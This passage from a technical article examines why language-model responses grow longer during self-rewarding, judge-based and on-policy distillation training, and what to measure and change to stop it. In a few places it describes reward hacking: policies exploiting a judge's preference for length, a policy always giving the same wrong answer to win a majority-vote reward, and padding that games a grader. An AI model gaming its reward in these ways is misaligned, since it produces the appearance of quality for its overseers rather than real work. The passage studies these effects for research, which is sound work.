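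*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the approach with Llama 3 8B and changed how the pairs are chosen. Its authors blame the judge's preference for length for what they call "length explosion" under ordinary selection. For each prompt, the model writes seven responses and scores each up to 11 times. If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest average scores, the method treats every response above

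$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\,S_{\min}$$

as about equally good and picks the shortest of them as the preferred one. At the other end, it picks the longest response with a score below $(1-\rho)S_{\min} + \rho S_{\max}$ as the rejected one. If the scores run from 3.6 to 4.6 and $\rho$ is 0.4, the preferred response is the shortest one scoring at least 4.2, and the rejected one is the longest scoring at most 4.0. Setting $\rho$ to zero restores selection by score alone.

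The paper also gives the model a third role, meta-judge, in which it compares pairs of its own judgments. The model is then trained to produce the better ones.

| Method, with length-aware selection | Round | Average characters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model for both | – | 1,943 | 25.10% | 25.47% |
| Self-rewarding | 1 | 1,983 | 27.12% | 26.93% |
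| | 2 | 1,940 | 29.77% | 30.38% |
| | 3 | 1,967 | 34.59% | 34.87% |
| | 4 | 2,005 | 35.37% | 35.49% |
| Meta-rewarding | 1 | 1,949 | 27.62% | 27.85% |
| | 2 | 2,001 | 33.29% | 32.66% |
| | 3 | 2,064 | 37.24% | 35.45% |
| | 4 | 2,003 | 39.45% | 39.44% |

Win rates rose while length barely changed, so self-judged training can improve scores without lengthening responses. To test the selection rule, the researchers switched it off in the fourth round. In the self-rewarding run, responses then averaged 2,063 characters instead of 2,005. The raw win rate was 36.11% instead of 35.37%, which on its own would have favoured turning the rule off, but the length-controlled rate was lower, at 34.68% instead of 35.49%. A stronger setting, with $\rho = 0.3$, cut the average response to 1,806 characters, lowered the raw rate to 31.95% and raised the length-controlled rate slightly, to 35.83%.

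This is a limited test of the feedback loop because the rule was off for only one round, after three rounds that had controlled length. In that round, responses grew by about 5% in the self-rewarding run and 7% in the meta-rewarding run, compared with 42% and then 64% in Yuan's experiment. The two studies used different models, prompts and starting lengths, so the selection rule may not explain the difference. Running all four rounds with and without the rule would show whether the growth compounds.

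### When training changes the judge

When a model judges its own outputs, its biases can change during training, whereas those of a fixed reward model stay the same. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the meta-judge preferred longer judgments, so the researchers discarded pairs whose preferred judgment exceeded a length limit. The meta-judge also came to favour whichever judgment gave the response a higher score, doing so in 63% of comparisons before its training and 98% after one more round.

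The judge's average score for one fixed set of responses rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of five over two rounds of this training. As scores approach the maximum, differences in quality become harder to see, and any small preference for length has more influence on which response wins. The researchers stopped training the judge after the second round.

Training against a judge can lengthen responses even if the judge is a separate, fixed model. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), responses grew from about 1,900 tokens on legal tasks and 2,400 on financial tasks to about 4,900 on both, whichever judge the researchers used. These runs had no effective KL penalty. The paper does not establish how much of the added text was useful and how much exploited the judges. In another run, the average response shrank from 808 tokens to about one token within 40 steps, and scores fell below the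 starting level.

A different kind of model-based reward may avoid this growth in response length. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) has a model guess the instruction from the response alone, and rewards the policy according to how closely the guess matches the real instruction. Off-topic padding makes the guess worse. The paper reports that training with this reward under GRPO improved benchmark scores without making responses longer. The reward could still have a weakness unrelated to length, because a response that restated the instruction might also score well.

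### Rewards based on the model's own confidence

Other methods replace the judge's written verdict with a reward computed from the policy's own probabilities or from agreement among its answers. These methods need no labels, and their effect on length depends heavily on the reward formula.

| Reward | Formula for a response $y$ | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | $\beta \sum_t \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ | Favours longer responses among the policy's own |
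| Total log-probability | $\sum_t \log \pi_\theta$ | Favours short responses |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{\lvert y\rvert}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta$ | Favours predictable text, including repetition |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one, otherwise 0 | Indifferent to length, if the response finishes |

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses the implicit reward from a DPO-trained model to label new pairs for the next round of DPO. To offset this reward's preference for length, the method subtracts $\alpha|y|$ from it, where $|y|$ is the response's length, and tunes $\alpha$ until the preferred and rejected responses in each round's data have nearly the same average length. In an individual pair, the preferred response can still be the longer one.

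*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses the second in a theoretical study of self-rewarding training, where a response's reward is its total log-probability under the current policy. Each further token lowers this total or leaves it unchanged. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ towards the current policy, the best next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}.$$

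If $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. Suppose a model gives one stock reply a probability of 10% and spreads the other 90% evenly over a million different long answers. After one round, the stock reply has a probability of more than 99.99%. The long answers lose probability because their share is split among so many wordings. Real training would shift the probabilities in the same direction, but not as far.

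Dividing by length removes this preference but creates one for predictable repetition, which raises a response's average as the padding discussed earlier does. On-policy distillation with own-score credit does not reward such padding, but here the whole response receives the average as its reward, so reinforcement learning favours the repetition. A reward for low average entropy has the same weakness, because a model stuck in a loop is nearly certain of its next token.

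Majority voting has no such term. The software samples several responses to a question, treats their most common final answer as correct and trains on that. A truncated response has no final answer, so it normally loses the vote, and training favours responses that finish. But if the code counts a missing answer as a vote, truncated responses could win once they are common enough, and training would then reward running out of tokens.

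A policy can also earn the maximum reward from a majority vote by always giving the same wrong answer to a question, without reasoning at length. In GRPO, it then receives no further signal on that question. So a majority-vote reward seems more likely to leave a policy stuck on wrong answers, perhaps short ones, than to make its answers longer, as a length-biased judge does.

### When the longer answer is better

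Judges can have good reasons to prefer longer responses. *Judging the Judges* also gave its five models pairs in which the shorter version was missing part of the answer. All five usually chose the complete version, with accuracies between 88% and 100%. Even Claude Sonnet 4, which preferred the shorter response when the extra text was filler, preferred the longer one when the extra text added content. A judge that ignored length could still recognise a missing part, but a penalty on every token would count against supplying it.

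People also like some detail. AlpacaEval's developers did not control for length at first because they had found similar preferences in human raters. Singhal and colleagues accept that longer answers can be more informative, and about half of their Stack Exchange policy's reward gain did not come from a shift to longer responses.

The policy improved even in the run by Liu, Zhou and colleagues that produced responses of 5,600 characters. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 29.6% after the first round to 45.5% after the third. But the version with a length term reached 50.5% with responses less than half as long, so most of the added length was unnecessary for the improvement.

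## How to tell a feedback loop from useful growth in length

Responses may grow because the model has learned to reason for longer, because a loss or judge favours length, or because the model no longer stops reliably. A feedback loop can amplify any of these causes. The three look alike on a chart of average length, so telling them apart requires extra measurements during training, followed by short runs that change one thing at a time.

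### What to record during training

The truncation rate helps developers interpret the average length, which includes both finished and truncated responses. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, a rise in truncation from 4% to 8% adds about 300 tokens to the average even if finished responses stay the same length. Developers should therefore plot the length of finished responses separately.

To measure repetition, Luo and colleagues compress the last 10,000 characters of each long rollout with the standard program zlib and calculate

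$$\text{compression ratio} = \frac{\text{bytes before compression}}{\text{bytes after compression}}.$$

They count the rollout as highly repetitive if the ratio exceeds 10. When a passage repeats recent text, zlib replaces it with a short pointer that records how far back to go and how much to copy. One pointer can cover up to 258 bytes. If a 50-character sentence fills the whole tail, zlib stores the sentence once, followed by about 39 pointers, and the ratio is near 100. Ordinary prose has few long repeats, so its ratio is usually two or three.

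A high compression ratio is good evidence of a loop, but the test can miss loops. If ordinary text shrinks by a factor of 2.3, a loop whose repeating unit is longer than about 2,000 characters stays below the threshold. A model that restates one doubt in new words each time also stays below it. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, most responses would be too short for the test to apply.

The probability of stopping should be a sum over all end tokens. Suppose a student's probability for the document-end token falls from 80% to 5% while its probability for the turn-end token rises from near zero to 75%. A chart of the document-end token alone would suggest that the probability of stopping had collapsed, although the student stops as often as before. Yang and colleagues measure the sum at the last position of each rollout, where truncation can distort it. Measuring it just after the first complete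 answer, on a fixed set of responses, would avoid that problem.

### Length, correctness and difficulty

GRPO's division by response length should mainly lengthen wrong answers, so it helps to plot the lengths of right and wrong answers separately. *R²PO* (2026) gives a small example from 100 school maths problems. After 100 steps of GRPO, right answers still averaged 212 tokens, while wrong ones had grown from 281 to 295. This fits the prediction, but the problems that a model gets wrong also change during training, and a few hard ones could account for the 14-token increase in such a small sample.

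A difference in length between right and wrong answers at a single point in training does little to distinguish a feedback loop from useful growth. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026) cites results in which longer responses were less often correct in all three models tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the paper classes as not trained with GRPO. The gap was larger in the two models that the paper links to GRPO or a variant.

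Comparing many responses to the same problem, as *Re²* (2026) does with 128 per problem, removes the effect of difficulty. Even then, a long response may be wrong because of an early mistake that also made it long. When *Re²* had models continue from truncated wrong responses, the first 20% of the text was usually enough to lower accuracy significantly. In such cases, a shorter response might have been wrong too.

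Easy problems are a useful control, since a model that already solves them every time has no need to write more. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that responses to such problems still grew during reinforcement learning, though less than responses to hard ones. GRPO gets no signal from groups in which every answer is right, so those groups can't have caused the growth. The paper suggests that training on hard problems made the model more likely to use words that begin another round of reasoning on any problem. Growth on easy problems is therefore evidence of waste, but it can be a side effect of learning something useful on hard ones.

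A more direct test of usefulness is to cut responses off at several points, ask the model for its answer immediately, and compare accuracy across the cuts. If accuracy on hard problems keeps rising through the later cuts, at least some of the extra text is useful.

### Why the objective can improve while the model gets worse

In on-policy distillation (OPD), a falling KL divergence between student and teacher normally suggests that the student is learning, but it can also fall because the student is writing more loops, since the average is taken over the student's current text. Suppose the divergence is 0.2 nats per token in ordinary text and 0.001 in loops. If loops grow from 2% to 60% of the tokens, the batch average falls from about 0.196 to 0.081, although the student is no closer to the teacher on either kind of text.

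The average advantage can mislead in the same way, as it did in the two collapsing runs from *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* described earlier. Developers can guard against this by plotting the objective next to accuracy and measuring the divergence on a fixed set of complete responses.

Splitting the advantage between repetitive and ordinary tokens shows where the improvement comes from. The log should include each group's token count and total advantage, because a high average over a few tokens has little effect. It should also list the tokens that leave a loop separately, since their advantages show whether the teacher is training the student to leave loops or stay in them.

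The gap between the teacher's average scores on right and wrong answers is another useful signal, but an early negative gap is a weak reason to abandon a run. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, the gap started out negative for one of the four teachers, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with extra reinforcement learning, but it later became positive, and that teacher produced the most accurate student. Padding can distort these averages, so total scores are worth recording too.

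### Freezing the rollouts

None of these measurements can show that the model's own outputs are causing the growth. In the most direct test, the developer saves the model shortly before its responses lengthen and continues training two copies with the same prompts, teacher and loss. One copy trains on new rollouts that it generates at every step, while the other trains on a fixed set that the saved model generated. The developer periodically compares the lengths of the two copies' answers to a separate set of prompts.

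If only the copy with fresh rollouts writes longer answers, the growth depends on feedback. If answers grow equally in both copies, the loss alone is enough to cause the growth. If they grow in both but by different amounts, the difference estimates how much the feedback adds.

The closest published experiment is in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (NVIDIA and UCLA, October 2026), which compares ordinary OPD with a version called Semi-OPD. In Semi-OPD, the initial student answers about 14,000 maths prompts once and trains on those answers throughout. Both versions used the same prompts in the same order, one response per prompt and the same loss. The advantages still changed during Semi-OPD training because the software recalculated the student's probabilities on the fixed text.

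They tested 17 pairs of models on four sets of competition problems. At the last shared evaluation, frozen rollouts gave higher accuracy than fresh ones in 14 pairs, by up to 13.1 percentage points, and lower accuracy in the other three, by 0.1 to 2.6 points. The gains were generally largest where the two models' most likely tokens overlapped least at the start. Switching the students in those pairs from frozen to fresh rollouts moved their accuracy towards the level that ordinary OPD reaches from scratch. Training on fresh rollouts can therefore do harm that training on frozen ones with the same loss does not.

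The evidence is weaker for length. In 15 of the 16 pairs measured, the training rollouts under ordinary OPD ended up 7% to 113% longer than the frozen ones. But the frozen rollouts could not change, so this comparison shows only that ordinary OPD lengthened responses. Testing the feedback loop would require the length of new responses from the students trained on frozen text, and the paper reports only their accuracy.

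The same applies to its measure of self-correction, which counts words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm" per 1,000 characters. These words became more common under ordinary OPD, eventually exceeding the teacher's rate in the pairs shown. The count can catch loops that compression misses. For example, one student, asked for the hundreds digit of a sum, found the right digit, 2, after roughly 6,600 tokens, then kept reconsidering whether it was 2 or 3 until it ran out of tokens at 16,384. However, the list also includes common words such as "but" and "no", so a higher count may only reflect a change of style.

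### What else freezing changes

Freezing the text fixes the prefixes and, with a loss that scores only sampled tokens, also fixes how often each next token appears. In the earlier example of mismatched end tokens, the student stopped with the document-end token 80% of the time, and the teacher gave that token a probability of 0.0001%. Suppose training has already lowered the student's probability to 5%. With fresh rollouts, the average update changes the token's logit by about −0.37. On frozen text, the token still appears 80% of the time, so the average change is about −8.2.

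A false penalty on stopping can therefore be much stronger on frozen text. This may help explain why Semi-OPD did worse than ordinary OPD when training started from a base student, though the researchers attribute that result to the poor quality of the student's initial answers. Scoring the whole vocabulary at each frozen prefix would avoid the problem, because the student's current probabilities would weight the tokens. Semi-OPD also beat ordinary OPD with a loss over the most likely tokens, which comes close to scoring the whole vocabulary, so the distortion doesn't explain all of Semi-OPD's advantage.

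The source of the fixed text also matters. Students trained on fixed responses from the teacher did worse than those trained on fixed responses from the initial student. A developer who replaces fresh rollouts with the teacher's text changes both which model wrote the text and whether it is fixed.

*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* gives a reason to doubt that responses grow longer only through feedback. It compares training a base Qwen3 student with 0.6 billion parameters on the teacher's text and on fresh student text, with either forward or reverse KL computed over the whole vocabulary. In training with up to 4,096 tokens, reverse KL often pushed responses towards the test limit of 8,192. The source of the text had a much smaller effect on length.

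Mismatched end tokens could produce this pattern, since the student was a base model and the teachers were post-trained. Forward KL pushes each token's logit by the teacher's probability minus the student's. If the teacher gives the turn-end token 95% and the student almost never uses it, the push is about +0.95. Under reverse KL, the push is close to zero, whether the student or the teacher wrote the text. The paper attributes the growth to collapsing entropy and does not test the end-token explanation. But at least in its experiments, much of the growth does not seem to have needed fresh rollouts.

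### Changing one part of the training at a time

Freezing shows how much the feedback contributes, but not why the loss favours length. To find out why, a developer can start several runs from the same checkpoint and change only one suspected cause in each.

If GRPO's division by response length is making responses longer, replacing it with a constant should slow the growth in the length of wrong answers, especially once the reward has levelled off. Right answers should change less or even get longer. The test has to keep the division by the standard deviation, which Dr. GRPO removes. The change also gives long responses more weight in the batch, so two effects may cancel out in the average length. Measuring right and wrong answers separately may still reveal them.

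Two changes can test whether responses are growing because end tokens are handled wrongly. If the student already produces a valid end token that the software ignores, adding that token to the stop list should fix the problem at once. If the loss penalises the student's usual end token, extending the list should have almost no effect, but scoring all end tokens as one stop action should shorten responses, as it did in the Qwen3 experiment. If responses still grow after both changes, the growth has a different cause or more than one cause.

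**Budget.** If text late in the response sustains the growth, training with a smaller token budget should delay or prevent it. The resulting models should all be tested with the same, larger budget, because a small one can hide a model's inability to stop. Li and colleagues trained the same pair of models for 200 steps with six budgets between 500 and 15,000 tokens. Budgets of 3,000 and 7,000 worked best, while the runs with 10,000 and 15,000 became unstable late in training. With the largest budget, the student's uncertainty first rose at the end of its responses and then spread towards the beginning.

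This fits Li and colleagues' view that the teacher's scores are unreliable late in a response. They also had the teacher take over from the student in responses of more than 16,000 tokens. The teacher was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points more accurate when it took over after 16,000. Responses this long probably come from hard problems or failed attempts, so the decline may be smaller in typical responses.

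A large token budget is not always harmful. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, the same student and teacher, with a limit of 16,384 tokens, were the only pair whose training rollouts became shorter. Raising the limit hurt a pair with low overlap and helped one with higher overlap.

Lowering the limit also removes late reasoning and late end tokens from the loss. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) describes a method that could serve as a control. It stops each rollout at a random point and weights each remaining token in inverse proportion to its chance of being kept, so a token with a one-in-four chance counts four times. The average update should then stay about the same, although the rollouts are shorter. If a fixed lower limit prevents the growth and random stopping does not, the fixed limit probably worked by removing late tokens from the loss.

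### Errors in grading and prompting

It makes sense to regrade the stored responses before starting any of these runs, because a drop in accuracy can come from the grader. Yang and colleagues tested a Qwen3 teacher on competition problems with DAPO's official grader, which looks for the word "Answer:" in the last 300 characters and reads what follows. The teacher scored 6.28%, and several students appeared to outperform it. Many of the teacher's answers were in displayed formulas, sometimes starting on the next line, which the grader could misread. After they added support for these layouts, without changing the rule for comparing answers, the teacher scored 24.34%.

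Whether padding lowers the score also depends on the grader. A response that gives the right answer and then rambles for more than 300 characters can fail under DAPO's grader, but a grader that takes the last boxed answer may still accept it. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the student boxed the right answer after 1,094 tokens and then repeated the "Final Answer" block 704 times, so 86.6% of the response was redundant. The last complete box still held the right answer, unlike in the example with 149 invented subproblems.

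Recording whether the first and last answers in each response are correct can distinguish a failure to stop from a loss of ability. If first answers stay accurate while last answers get worse, the student can still solve the problems but spoils its answers by continuing. First-answer accuracy shouldn't replace the normal score, because it ignores useful corrections made later in the response.

Prompt templates can change both length and accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained the same student with three templates, keeping the stop action the same, and tested each trained student in two formats. Students trained with DAPO's template generally wrote shorter responses in both formats, and were about as accurate as the others when the test asked for a boxed answer. Li and colleagues found that switching to the wording used in the teacher's own training raised the student's accuracy on the same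 problems. Comparing two runs with different templates therefore can't show how a change in the loss affects length.

### Symptoms, causes and tests

In this table, each symptom suggests where to look first, and several causes can operate at once.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| The stopping probability falls from the first steps, and the teacher prefers another end token | Mismatched end tokens | Score all end tokens as one stop action |
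| Wrong answers lengthen after the reward has levelled off, while right answers do not | Division by response length | Replace only that division with a constant |
| Truncation and repetition jump after a calm period | Repetition that fresh rollouts amplify | Branch before the jump, freeze the rollouts and measure new responses |
| Uncertainty rises first at the end of long responses | Unreliable late scores | Lower only the training budget and test with a fixed larger one |
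| The raw win rate rises much faster than the length-controlled one | A judge that prefers length | Compare responses of similar length |
| Last answers get worse while first answers stay accurate | Padding after the answer | Regrade stored responses and measure stopping after the first answer |
| Accuracy and length rise on hard problems, while easy ones change little | Useful reasoning | Cut responses short and check whether accuracy falls |

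### A fictional training log

The following log is invented. A base student learns from a post-trained teacher by OPD, with a budget of 8,000 tokens and a reverse KL loss over the whole vocabulary. The stopping probability is the total probability of all end tokens just after the first answer, measured on a fixed set of responses.

| Step | Average tokens | Truncated | Highly repetitive | Stopping probability | KL per token | Last answer right | First answer right |
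|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 4% | 1% | 82% | 0.30 | 30% | 31% |
| 50 | 1,300 | 8% | 1% | 45% | 0.22 | 36% | 38% |
| 100 | 2,900 | 28% | 6% | 9% | 0.12 | 35% | 42% |
| 150 | 6,900 | 83% | 41% | 0.4% | 0.03 | 17% | 43% |

At step 50, truncated responses account for about 320 of the 400 extra tokens, and finished responses have grown only from about 600 tokens to 720. The stopping probability has almost halved while repetition has not changed, so the trouble with stopping came before the loops. The run still looks successful because accuracy is up, the KL divergence is down, and somewhat longer responses are what one might expect from a model that is learning to reason.

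By step 100, the gap between first and last answers has widened to seven points, so the student is replacing some correct answers with wrong ones. At step 150, the divergence and the usual accuracy score are both at their lowest. First answers are still as accurate as before, which suggests that the student is failing to stop rather than losing mathematical ability.

The developer then compares the two models' end tokens and finds that they prefer different ones. To see how much this matters, she returns to the checkpoint from step 50 and trains four copies for another 100 steps. New responses to a separate set of prompts have these average lengths:

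| | Fresh rollouts | Frozen rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 6,900 | 3,400 |
| End tokens scored as one stop action | 1,100 | 1,000 |

With the original loss, responses grow by 5,600 tokens on fresh rollouts and by 2,100 on frozen ones. The loss lengthens responses even without feedback, and feedback from fresh rollouts adds another 3,500 tokens. Scoring the end tokens together removes the growth in both cases, so the mismatch is the main cause in this run and the feedback amplifies it.

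She would still need to repeat each branch a few times, because when a run near a threshold collapses can depend on chance, and a single lucky run could make an ineffective correction seem to work.

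## What stops the loop, and at what cost

The surest way to stop the loop is to remove whatever makes the objective favour length. Dr. GRPO's constant divisor does this for GRPO, and scoring all end tokens as one stop action does it for mismatched models. In DPO, a length term offsets a judge's preference for long answers. But developers may not know which cause they face, and K2-Horizon's late collapse happened even when the loss merged its end tokens. Most remedies therefore act elsewhere in the loop, on the training text, the size of the scores, how far the policy can drift, or length itself.

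### Mixing complete solutions into the training text

Luo and colleagues propose Stable-OPD, which adds two terms to the OPD loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}} + \lambda_{\text{gold}}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{gold}}}\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s) \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s))\big].$$

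The middle term is ordinary supervised training on a fixed set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{gold}}$ of complete, correct solutions. DeepSeek-R1 generated these solutions, and Luo and colleagues discarded any that were wrong or longer than 8,192 tokens. At each step, the student trains on one solution per prompt alongside its own rollouts. The last term is a KL penalty towards a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, such as the student before OPD.

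The solutions help most when the student has almost lost the ability to stop. If it gives the end token a probability of 0.1% where a solution ends, supervised training pushes that token's logit up by 0.999. When the student trains on its own text, it samples the end token there only 0.1% of the time, so even with an advantage of +5 the average push would be only about 0.005.

In the main experiments, the teacher was OpenThinker3-7B. The table gives average accuracy over six maths benchmarks:

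| Training | 1.5B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 19.1% |
| Supervised, on 46,000 solutions | 31.9% | 44.1% |
| GRPO | 30.1% | 45.5% |
| OPD | 28.9% | 43.8% |
| Stable-OPD | 36.1% | 47.6% |

Luo and colleagues' headline figure is an average improvement of 7.2%. This is the smaller student's gain in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks. The larger student gained 3.8 points.

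They tested the two additions on the smaller student with another teacher, the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. OPD alone scored 28.0%, adding the KL penalty raised this to 29.7%, and adding the solutions as well raised it to 35.7%. The solutions thus account for 6.0 of the 7.7 points gained, at least when added second. They did not test the solutions without the penalty.

The solutions could raise accuracy by stabilising training or by teaching more mathematics. Both OPD and Stable-OPD began with supervised training on 33,000 solutions and then used another 13,000 prompts, but only Stable-OPD also trained on the solutions to those prompts. Supervised training on all 46,000 solutions, without any teacher scores, beat OPD by 3.0 points for the smaller student and 0.3 for the larger one. For the smaller student, replacing OPD with supervised training on the extra solutions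 would therefore have achieved about two fifths of Stable-OPD's gain over OPD. Stable-OPD beat supervised training by 4.2 points for the smaller student and 3.5 for the larger one, which is better evidence than its lead over OPD that combining the two methods helps.

The added text may also contain skills that OPD cannot easily supply. Cui and colleagues tested students on three years of AIME problems before and after two successful OPD runs. After extra sampling and manual checks, they found no problem that only the trained student could solve. OPD had made right answers more frequent on problems the student could already solve. A worked solution from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, can show the student steps it would never have tried.

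A useful control would reuse solutions from the first 33,000, which the student has already seen. These would still provide complete endings but little new mathematics. If most of the gain remained, stability would be the better explanation.

The evidence for stability is stronger than the evidence for accuracy. With OpenThinker3-7B as the teacher, the smaller student's truncation and repetition rates stayed flat throughout training. With the other teacher, both rates rose slightly near the end, much later and less sharply than under OPD, so Stable-OPD may only delay the problem in some teacher-student pairs.

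Developers can also train the student on solutions before OPD starts. When Cui and colleagues replaced the base student in their collapsing pair with a version that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, it did not collapse. It averaged 16.4% accuracy over four competition sets, compared with 10.2% for the base student after OPD, but it was stronger from the start. Training on solutions first does not always prevent collapse. Luo and colleagues' students had trained on 33,000 solutions before OPD and still collapsed.

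Fixed solutions lose part of the benefit of on-policy training because they never show the student how to continue from its own mistakes. A stronger model also has to write them. Whether the student wrote the text may matter more than whether the text is fresh. In the earlier comparison of frozen and fresh rollouts, students often did better when trained on their own frozen answers than on fresh ones, but worse when trained on fixed answers from the teacher.

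### Letting the teacher choose some tokens

A developer can keep generating new rollouts but let the teacher influence them, for example by sampling each token from a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}} = \alpha\,\pi_T + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_\theta.$$

If the teacher would stop with 95% probability and the student with 5%, a mixture that gives the teacher a weight of $\alpha = 0.2$ stops with 23% probability. More rollouts then end properly, and the student trains on endings it would rarely have produced itself.

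The mixture helps much less inside an established loop. In the earlier example, where the teacher leaves the loop once in 2,500 tokens and the student once in 100,000, the mixture leaves about once in 11,000. Because the rollouts no longer come only from the student, the update also needs correction weights to keep the same average.

### Shorter or growing rollouts

A shorter generation budget limits how much text a loop can contribute. Zhang, Chai and colleagues start with a low limit and raise it during training, which they call Progressive OPD. The limit at step $k$ is

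$$H_k = \min\big(T,\ H_0 + \Delta H \lfloor k/\Delta k \rfloor\big),$$

where $T$ is the full budget and $H_0$ the starting limit. In their maths runs the limit rose by 9 tokens per step, so reaching the full 15,360 tokens would take up to about 1,700 steps. They also tried a permanently low limit, called Truncated OPD.

| Method | Accuracy, first pair | Hours | Accuracy, second pair | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
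| OPD, full budget | 54.8% | 29.7 | 73.0% | 39.6 |
| Progressive OPD | 55.1% | 10.1 | 73.5% | 10.0 |
| Truncated OPD, 25% of the budget | 55.0% | 10.2 | 73.9% | 10.4 |
| Truncated OPD, 10% of the budget | 53.3% | 5.3 | 74.1% | 5.2 |

These results show that short rollouts can reduce compute without losing much accuracy. They provide little evidence about whether short rollouts can fix a collapse, because ordinary OPD also worked well in both pairs. A limit of 1,536 tokens would cut off most rollouts on competition problems before they reached an answer, so a student that does not already stop on its own would have few chances to learn to do so.

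A permanently low limit fails when the end of a task requires different skills from the beginning. In a simulated navigation task used by Zhang, Chai and colleagues, the student had to steer around an obstacle to reach a target. It succeeded 93% of the time when it trained on the first quarter of each route, but never when it trained on only the first fifth. With Progressive OPD it succeeded every time, because that method eventually trained it on the whole route.

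Long proofs also seem to need long rollouts. *SimpleOPD* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) distilled SU-01, a model that writes olympiad proofs, into several students. One of them, Intern-S2-Preview, scored 38.8% on a proof benchmark after training with rollouts limited to 6,000 tokens, and 44.5% with a limit of 32,000. Both runs used other safeguards against length inflation, so the difference is how much the shorter limit lowers the score when training is already stable.

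### Limiting extreme scores

Other remedies keep the rollouts and change how strongly the teacher's scores affect the student. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* tests two ways of shrinking very large advantages. Hard clipping replaces everything outside a chosen range with the nearest limit, and log compression shrinks large values while keeping their order:

$$\tilde A_t = \mathrm{clip}(A_t, c_{\min}, c_{\max}) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \tilde A_t = \mathrm{sign}(A_t)\,\log(1+|A_t|).$$

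The student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the teachers were Qwen3 models with extra reinforcement learning. Average accuracy over seven maths benchmarks was:

| Teacher | Plain OPD | Hard clipping | Log compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 28.1% | 28.6% | 30.4% |
| 4B | 26.7% | 28.1% | 26.8% |

Log compression did best with the smaller teacher, and clipping did best with the larger one. According to the paper, this is because the larger teacher's extreme scores mix useful corrections with its own biases. Log compression preserves the ranking of those scores, including the biased part, whereas clipping removes that ranking. The differences are small, however, and different random seeds could change the order.

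Both methods need almost no extra computation, but the clipping limits have to suit the pair of models. Clipping also seems to help with a student that starts out stronger. The post-trained Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy collapsed when it learned from the 4B teacher by plain OPD. With clipping, the same model improved from 13.4% on AIME 2024 before training to 45.2% after.

Log compression slows a harmful update without changing its direction. In the earlier example of mismatched end tokens, it shrinks the false penalty on the document-end token from −13.6 to −2.7 and the score for continuing the text from −1.4 to −0.9. The average update still lowers the document-end token's logit, by 0.29 instead of 1.95. At a given prefix, updates stop only when all the tokens the student uses have equal scores. Because log compression keeps unequal scores unequal, it leads to the same final probabilities as plain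 OPD.

Hard clipping with a lower limit of −1 would give both tokens in the example a score of −1, which would remove the false preference for more text. But it would also hide the difference between a serious mistake and a small one whenever both scores fell below the limit.

### Correcting both kinds of mismatch

Yu and colleagues combine bounded penalties with a direct way to teach tokens the student rarely samples. Their method, TIDE, applies penalties only at the 20% of positions where the student most overestimates its sampled token compared with the teacher. There it replaces the advantage $a$ with

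$$h(a) = 2\big(e^{a/2} - 1\big),$$

which is close to $a$ for small disagreements but never falls below −2. The false penalty of −13.6 becomes about −2.0.

TIDE then looks at the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, the set $\mathcal{K}$, and rescales their probabilities to sum to one, giving $\tilde\pi_T$. At the 20% of positions where the student covers these tokens worst, it adds the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}} = -\sum_{v \in \mathcal{K}} \tilde\pi_T(v \mid s)\,\log \pi_\theta(v \mid s),$$

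multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. This raises the probability of tokens the teacher prefers even if the student never samples them.

On the mismatched pair behind the 149 subproblems, TIDE raised accuracy to 20.34% (20.20% elsewhere in the paper) and cut the average response by about two thirds, to 7,294 tokens. The share of responses without a boxed answer fell from 65.5% to 5.4%. Adding the parts separately gave:

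| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain OPD | 6.87% | 22,400 |
| Penalties at selected positions, unbounded | 14.58% | 29,700 |
| Penalties at selected positions, bounded | 18.57% | 23,600 |
| Added teacher tokens only | 18.32% | 13,900 |
| Both (TIDE) | 20.34% | 7,300 |

Bounding the penalties improved accuracy but left responses long. Most of the shortening depended on the added teacher tokens. Reducing their weight $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.25 barely changed accuracy, which was 20.09%, but lengthened responses to 26,900 tokens. Doubling the weight shortened responses to 5,100 tokens and lowered accuracy to 19.20%.

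TIDE may work partly by repairing the end-token mismatch in this pair. If the teacher gives the turn-end token 95% and the student gives it $10^{-11}$, the student's shortfall at that position is about 24 nats, so TIDE would almost certainly select that position and train the student directly on the token. Yu and colleagues do not test this. Comparing plain OPD and TIDE, both with merged end tokens, would show how much of TIDE's advantage remains.

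In a closely matched pair, where plain OPD already worked, TIDE raised accuracy only from 45.7% to 46.7% and left length almost unchanged. It makes the loss more complicated and adds several settings to tune. It also assumes that the teacher's preferred tokens are good ones, which may not be true inside a loop.

### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

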